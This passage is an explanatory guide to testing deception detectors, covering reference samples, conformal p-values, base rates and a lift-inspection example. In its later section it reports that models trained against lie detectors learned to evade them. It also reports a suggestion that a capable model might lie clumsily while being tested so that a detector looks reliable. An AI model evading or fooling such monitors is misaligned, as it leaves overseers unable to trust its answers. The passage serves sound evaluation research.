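A reference sample that differs from the people or models being examined will make honest answers look strange. The builders should say where the sample came from, who selected it and what they left out. Nobody could interpret the 20 statements in Jaswinder Singh's case without knowing how many others the government had read. The builders should also match the sample to the new answers on topic, language, type of speaker and instructions. Someone told to "describe everything" will give a longer account than someone asked "what happened?", whether or not either is lying.

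Suppose that 90% of the reference answers come from native speakers and 10% from learners, and that the detector flags 3% of honest native speakers and 23% of honest learners. Its false positive rate on the reference sample is 5%, an average that obscures the much higher rate for learners. In an office where half the applicants are learners, the overall rate will be 13%, even though neither group's rate has changed.

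### Fixing the direction

Before seeing any test results, the builders should write down whether closeness, distance or both will count as suspicious. This stops them from finding a pattern by accident and then explaining it.

*HalluCXR* (2026) examined AI descriptions of chest X-rays for invented content and divided them into five groups by length. The shares containing inventions, from the shortest group to the longest, were 59%, 35%, 75%, 93% and 97%. Short outputs from one model, BiomedCLIP, pushed up the figure for the shortest group, so it isn't good evidence that very short descriptions are suspicious in general. With a different model, a short description might be less likely to contain inventions.

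If both extremes count as signs of deception, the builders can't calculate an AUC directly from the distance. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) explains that the curve behind the AUC assumes that the probability of the event rises steadily with the score. Suppose half of all lies are very close to the reference, the other half are very far from it, and every truthful answer falls in between. A two-sided detector could separate the lies from the truthful answers perfectly, but the AUC of the distance would be 0.5, because half the lies score below every truthful answer and half score above. Before calculating the AUC, the builders have to convert the distance into a suspicion score that is high at both extremes, using a formula they fixed in advance.

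### Odd truths and ordinary lies

Test sets often contain ordinary truths and odd lies, which any measure of oddness can tell apart. A fair test also needs odd truths, such as a true report of an emu by a canal, and ordinary lies, such as a burglar's claim that he spent the evening at home. The builders should report errors separately for each kind of answer, and for answers flagged as too typical and too atypical, because an average can hide that one of these two rules doesn't help detect lies.

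Here is an invented result for a two-sided detector tested on 1,000 truthful answers and 1,000 deceptive ones:

| Band | Truthful answers | Deceptive answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very close (flagged) | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Middle | 900 | 150 | 0.17 |
| Far (flagged) | 50 | 800 | 16 |

The detector flags 85% of deceptive answers and 10% of truthful ones. If all flagged answers get the same score and ties count as half, the AUC is 0.875, which looks good even though one of the detector's rules is useless. That rule flags answers very close to the reference, and it adds 5% of deceptive answers and 5% of truthful ones to those flagged. Without it, the detector flags 80% of deceptive answers and 5% of truthful ones, and the AUC is still 0.875. The rule therefore doubles the number of truthful answers flagged without changing the AUC. In the three-band detector described earlier,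 each rule had some value, because the likelihood ratios at the two ends were 6 and 3.

Breaking results down by length can expose similar weaknesses. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), answers were sorted by length, and a detector's AUC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in every quarter but 0.865 in the longest tenth. The margin of error for that tenth was wide because it had only 31 answers. Anyone who plans to use the detector on long answers would need to test it on more of them before relying on either result.

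### Setting the threshold

Earlier examples assumed that truthful answers follow a bell curve, which real answers may not do. A *conformal p-value* avoids that assumption by ranking the new answer among the reference answers:

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1),

where *n* is the number of reference answers. Suppose there are 99 of them, and three are at least as extreme as the new one. Then p is 4/100, or 0.04, and a detector that flags everything at or below 0.05 will flag the answer.

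If a new answer is truthful and comes from the same source as the 99 reference answers, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five most extreme. This holds for any distance measure, provided the builders didn't use those 99 answers to design it. With fewer than 19 reference answers, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 can't flag anyone. A two-sided detector needs one p-value for closeness and another for distance, each with a threshold of 0.025, to keep the total false-positive rate at 5%.

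Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, emphasise that the 5% false positive rate is an average over all possible reference samples. A builder with only one sample may get a higher rate. With 99 reference answers and a one-sided threshold of 0.05, the real false positive rate will usually be between 2% and 10%. With 999, it will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. The paper also gives an adjusted p-value that keeps the false positive rate within the threshold for a chosen share of samples, such as 90%, but misses more outliers.

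The guarantee covers only false positives. The detector will catch 5% of deceivers' answers if they are spread like truthful ones, and fewer if they stay near the middle. A low p-value, like any one-class score, indicates only that the answer probably came from a different source, which may be an honest person from another country. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of the method for new data that differ from the reference in known ways. In the example with learners, such a correction could bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5%, but a single threshold would still flag learners far more often than native speakers.

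Builders therefore have to measure the false positive rate again on new answers from the setting where they will use the detector. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues did this in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) for software that detects attempts to get around a model's safety rules. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users. Mistakes in the code can also distort the results. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt Apollo Research's probe, they found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of individual words, pooled across honest answers, instead of one average score per answer. Correcting this lowered the share of lies caught on the role-playing collection from 96% to 73%.

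A detector can have a good AUC even when its threshold is badly set. EleutherAI reports that one of the organisers' probes in Aletheia's Quest had an AUC of 0.95 on one collection of Qwen answers, but its yes/no decisions had a balanced accuracy of only 0.64. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) adds that the detector with the higher AUC may perform worse at low false positive rates. The share of lies caught at a false positive rate the user can accept is a more useful measure to report.

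A detector that flags no truthful answers in a test may still produce false positives in use. Medical researchers estimate how often with the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* applies to drugs. If an event never happens in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*. A detector that flags none of 300 truthful answers may therefore have a false positive rate of up to about 1%, since a detector with that rate would pass the same test about 5% of the time. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of a million truthful answers. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which 300 answers from ten people are not.

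### Counting how many flags are right

A detector's user wants to know how many of the flagged answers are deceptive, and this depends heavily on the base rate. Take a detector that flags 60% of deceivers and 15% of truthful speakers, and suppose it examines 10,000 people:

| Deceivers | Deceivers flagged | Truthful speakers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3,000 | 750 | 80% |
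| 10% | 600 | 1,350 | 31% |
| 1% | 60 | 1,485 | 4% |

Researchers often test on equal numbers of lies and truths, as in the first row. If 80% of a detector's flags are correct in such a test, 24 out of 25 will be wrong where only 1% of people deceive. For half its flags to be correct at that base rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.6%. To support that claim, the builders would have to test it on 500 truthful answers and get no flags.

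A user can't take the base rate from a test collection, because its builders choose the situations. Every model that Hopkins and colleagues tested lied in more than 76% of the sandbagging scenarios, but in less than about 32% of the flattery scenarios. In principle, a user could estimate the base rate from the share of cases flagged, but the estimate is useful only when the error rates are known precisely. If the detector flags 19.5% of cases, a base rate of 10% fits the figures above. If the false positive rate is 18% instead of 15%, the same share of flags implies a base rate of only 3.6%.

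Bates and colleagues show that a standard procedure can limit the average share of flags that are wrong, even when the base rate is unknown. It sorts the p-values of *m* answers from lowest to highest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *k*/*m* times the target, and flags the first *k* answers. With 1,000 answers and a target of 10%, flagging 20 of them requires the twentieth-lowest p-value to be 0.002 or less. A reference sample of 99 can't produce a p-value below 0.01, so the procedure would flag either none of the 1,000 answers or at least 100. Here too, a "right" flag means only that the answer didn't come from the reference source.

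### New lies and speakers who know the rule

If builders test only on the kinds of lie they used for training, they may mistake a detector of denial, or of one model's habits, for a lie detector. They should leave whole kinds of lie, topics and speakers out of training, then test on those. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* tests its probes on three kinds of lie left out of training, although only one of its four models had data for all three. Builders should also report results separately for each setting. Some of the probes in Aletheia's Quest gave lies lower scores than honest answers in certain settings, and averaging across settings would have made those probes look weak instead of showing that their scores were sometimes reversed.

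Researchers should next test the detector on speakers who know the rule and want to beat it. For people, they can explain the cues to half the liars and offer a reward for passing. They should also explain the cues to some truthful speakers, who may start leaving out odd details. For models, they can use the detector in training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that models trained this way can become more honest or learn to evade the detector, in some cases still deceiving more than 85% of the time.

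Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models to fool their detectors, but regard doing so as an important next step. They also suggest that a capable model might recognise when a lie detector is being tested and lie clumsily on purpose, so that the detector looks reliable, and save its better lies for later. Nobody seems to have studied this directly.

### Simple rivals

An elaborate detector may be measuring something as simple as the length of an answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that length often detects a language model's fabrications as well as or better than more sophisticated methods. In *HalluCXR*, length alone had an AUC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and the type of question raised it only to 0.858. Length may still be useful, but it is easy to change, and a model told to keep its answers short won't necessarily fabricate less.

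Builders should therefore compare their detector with a baseline that uses only the answer's length, one that uses only the question, and a capable model asked whether the answer is a lie. The question-only baseline is the strictest test, because judges can do fairly well from the question alone, as they did with the 120 identical apologies. If a baseline that doesn't use the answer does as well as the detector, the detector's score is not evidence that it uses anything in the answer.

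### Checking flags against outside evidence

Once the detector is in use, someone has to check whether the flagged answers were false. In experiments with people, the strongest cue by far was whether a statement matched evidence that the speaker didn't know about, and builders can also use this comparison to measure how well a weaker cue is working. The person who checks shouldn't know which answers the detector flagged, since a flag could affect how they read an ambiguous document.

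The builders should also check some unflagged answers, because checking only the flagged ones would show how many accusations were right but not how many lies the detector missed. In the example with 10,000 people and 1,000 deceivers, the detector misses 400 deceivers, who are among the 8,050 unflagged speakers. Checking 200 of the unflagged speakers at random should find about ten deceivers, enough for a rough estimate of the number missed.

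### A plan for one detector

Suppose a company looks after 10,000 lifts, and its inspectors report on each one every month. Managers suspect that 2% of the reports come from inspectors who never visited the lift. Their detector compares each report with the same inspector's previous report on the same lift. It flags reports that are too similar, because the inspector may have copied the old one, and reports that are too different, because the inspector may have made up the details.

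At 2,000 of the lifts, an electronic lock records who enters the machine room. An inspector who files a report without opening the door knows he hasn't seen the lift and wants the company to believe he has. The detector's builders leave out cases where a caretaker might have let him in, and they count a visit to the wrong machine room as an honest error. A year of reports from these lifts should include about 480 false ones.

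For the reference sample, they draw 999 truthful reports at random from months they didn't use to design the measure of similarity. They compare the lifts that have locks with those that don't, because buildings with electronic locks may be newer. The detector flags a report if its p-value is 0.005 or less at either end, which should flag about 1% of truthful reports. If it also flags 40% of false ones, then each month it will flag 80 of the 200 false reports and 98 of the 9,800 truthful ones, so about 45% of its flags will be right.

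Before testing it, the builders agree on what the detector has to achieve:

| Test | Requirement | If the detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Each extreme separately | Flags false reports at least ten times as often as true ones | Remove that extreme |
| True reports on new lifts and on flooded ones | Flags no more than 2% of either | Use a separate reference sample for that group |
| Simple rival: reports filed too close together for the inspector to have travelled between the lifts | Detector finds more false reports for the same number of checks | Use the rival |
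| Inspectors who know the rule | Flags at least 10% of their false reports | Abandon the detector |

In this test, the ordinary truths are accurate reports on new lifts, and the odd ones are accurate reports on flooded machine rooms. New lifts rarely have faults, so an honest inspector may write almost the same report every month. If the detector flagged 60% of false reports on new lifts and 20% of true ones, a flag on such a report would have a likelihood ratio of only 3 and would raise the probability that the report is false from 2% to about 6%.

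If the detector meets the first three requirements, the managers try it on lifts without locks. They leave a card with a random word on it in each machine room. After the inspectors file their reports, the managers ask them for the word, checking every flagged report and a random sample of the others. An inspector who stayed at home is very unlikely to guess the word, though an honest one may have overlooked the card.

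In the last test, 30 inspectors learn how the detector works, and each writes ten reports on lifts they haven't visited, with a bonus for every report that passes. Suppose the detector flags three of these 300 reports. That is 1%, the same rate as for true reports, so a flag would be no evidence against an inspector who knows the rule. Inspectors talk to each other, so most would know it after the first few accusations. The builders should then abandon the detector, however well it did on last year's reports, and the company could spend the money on more locks.
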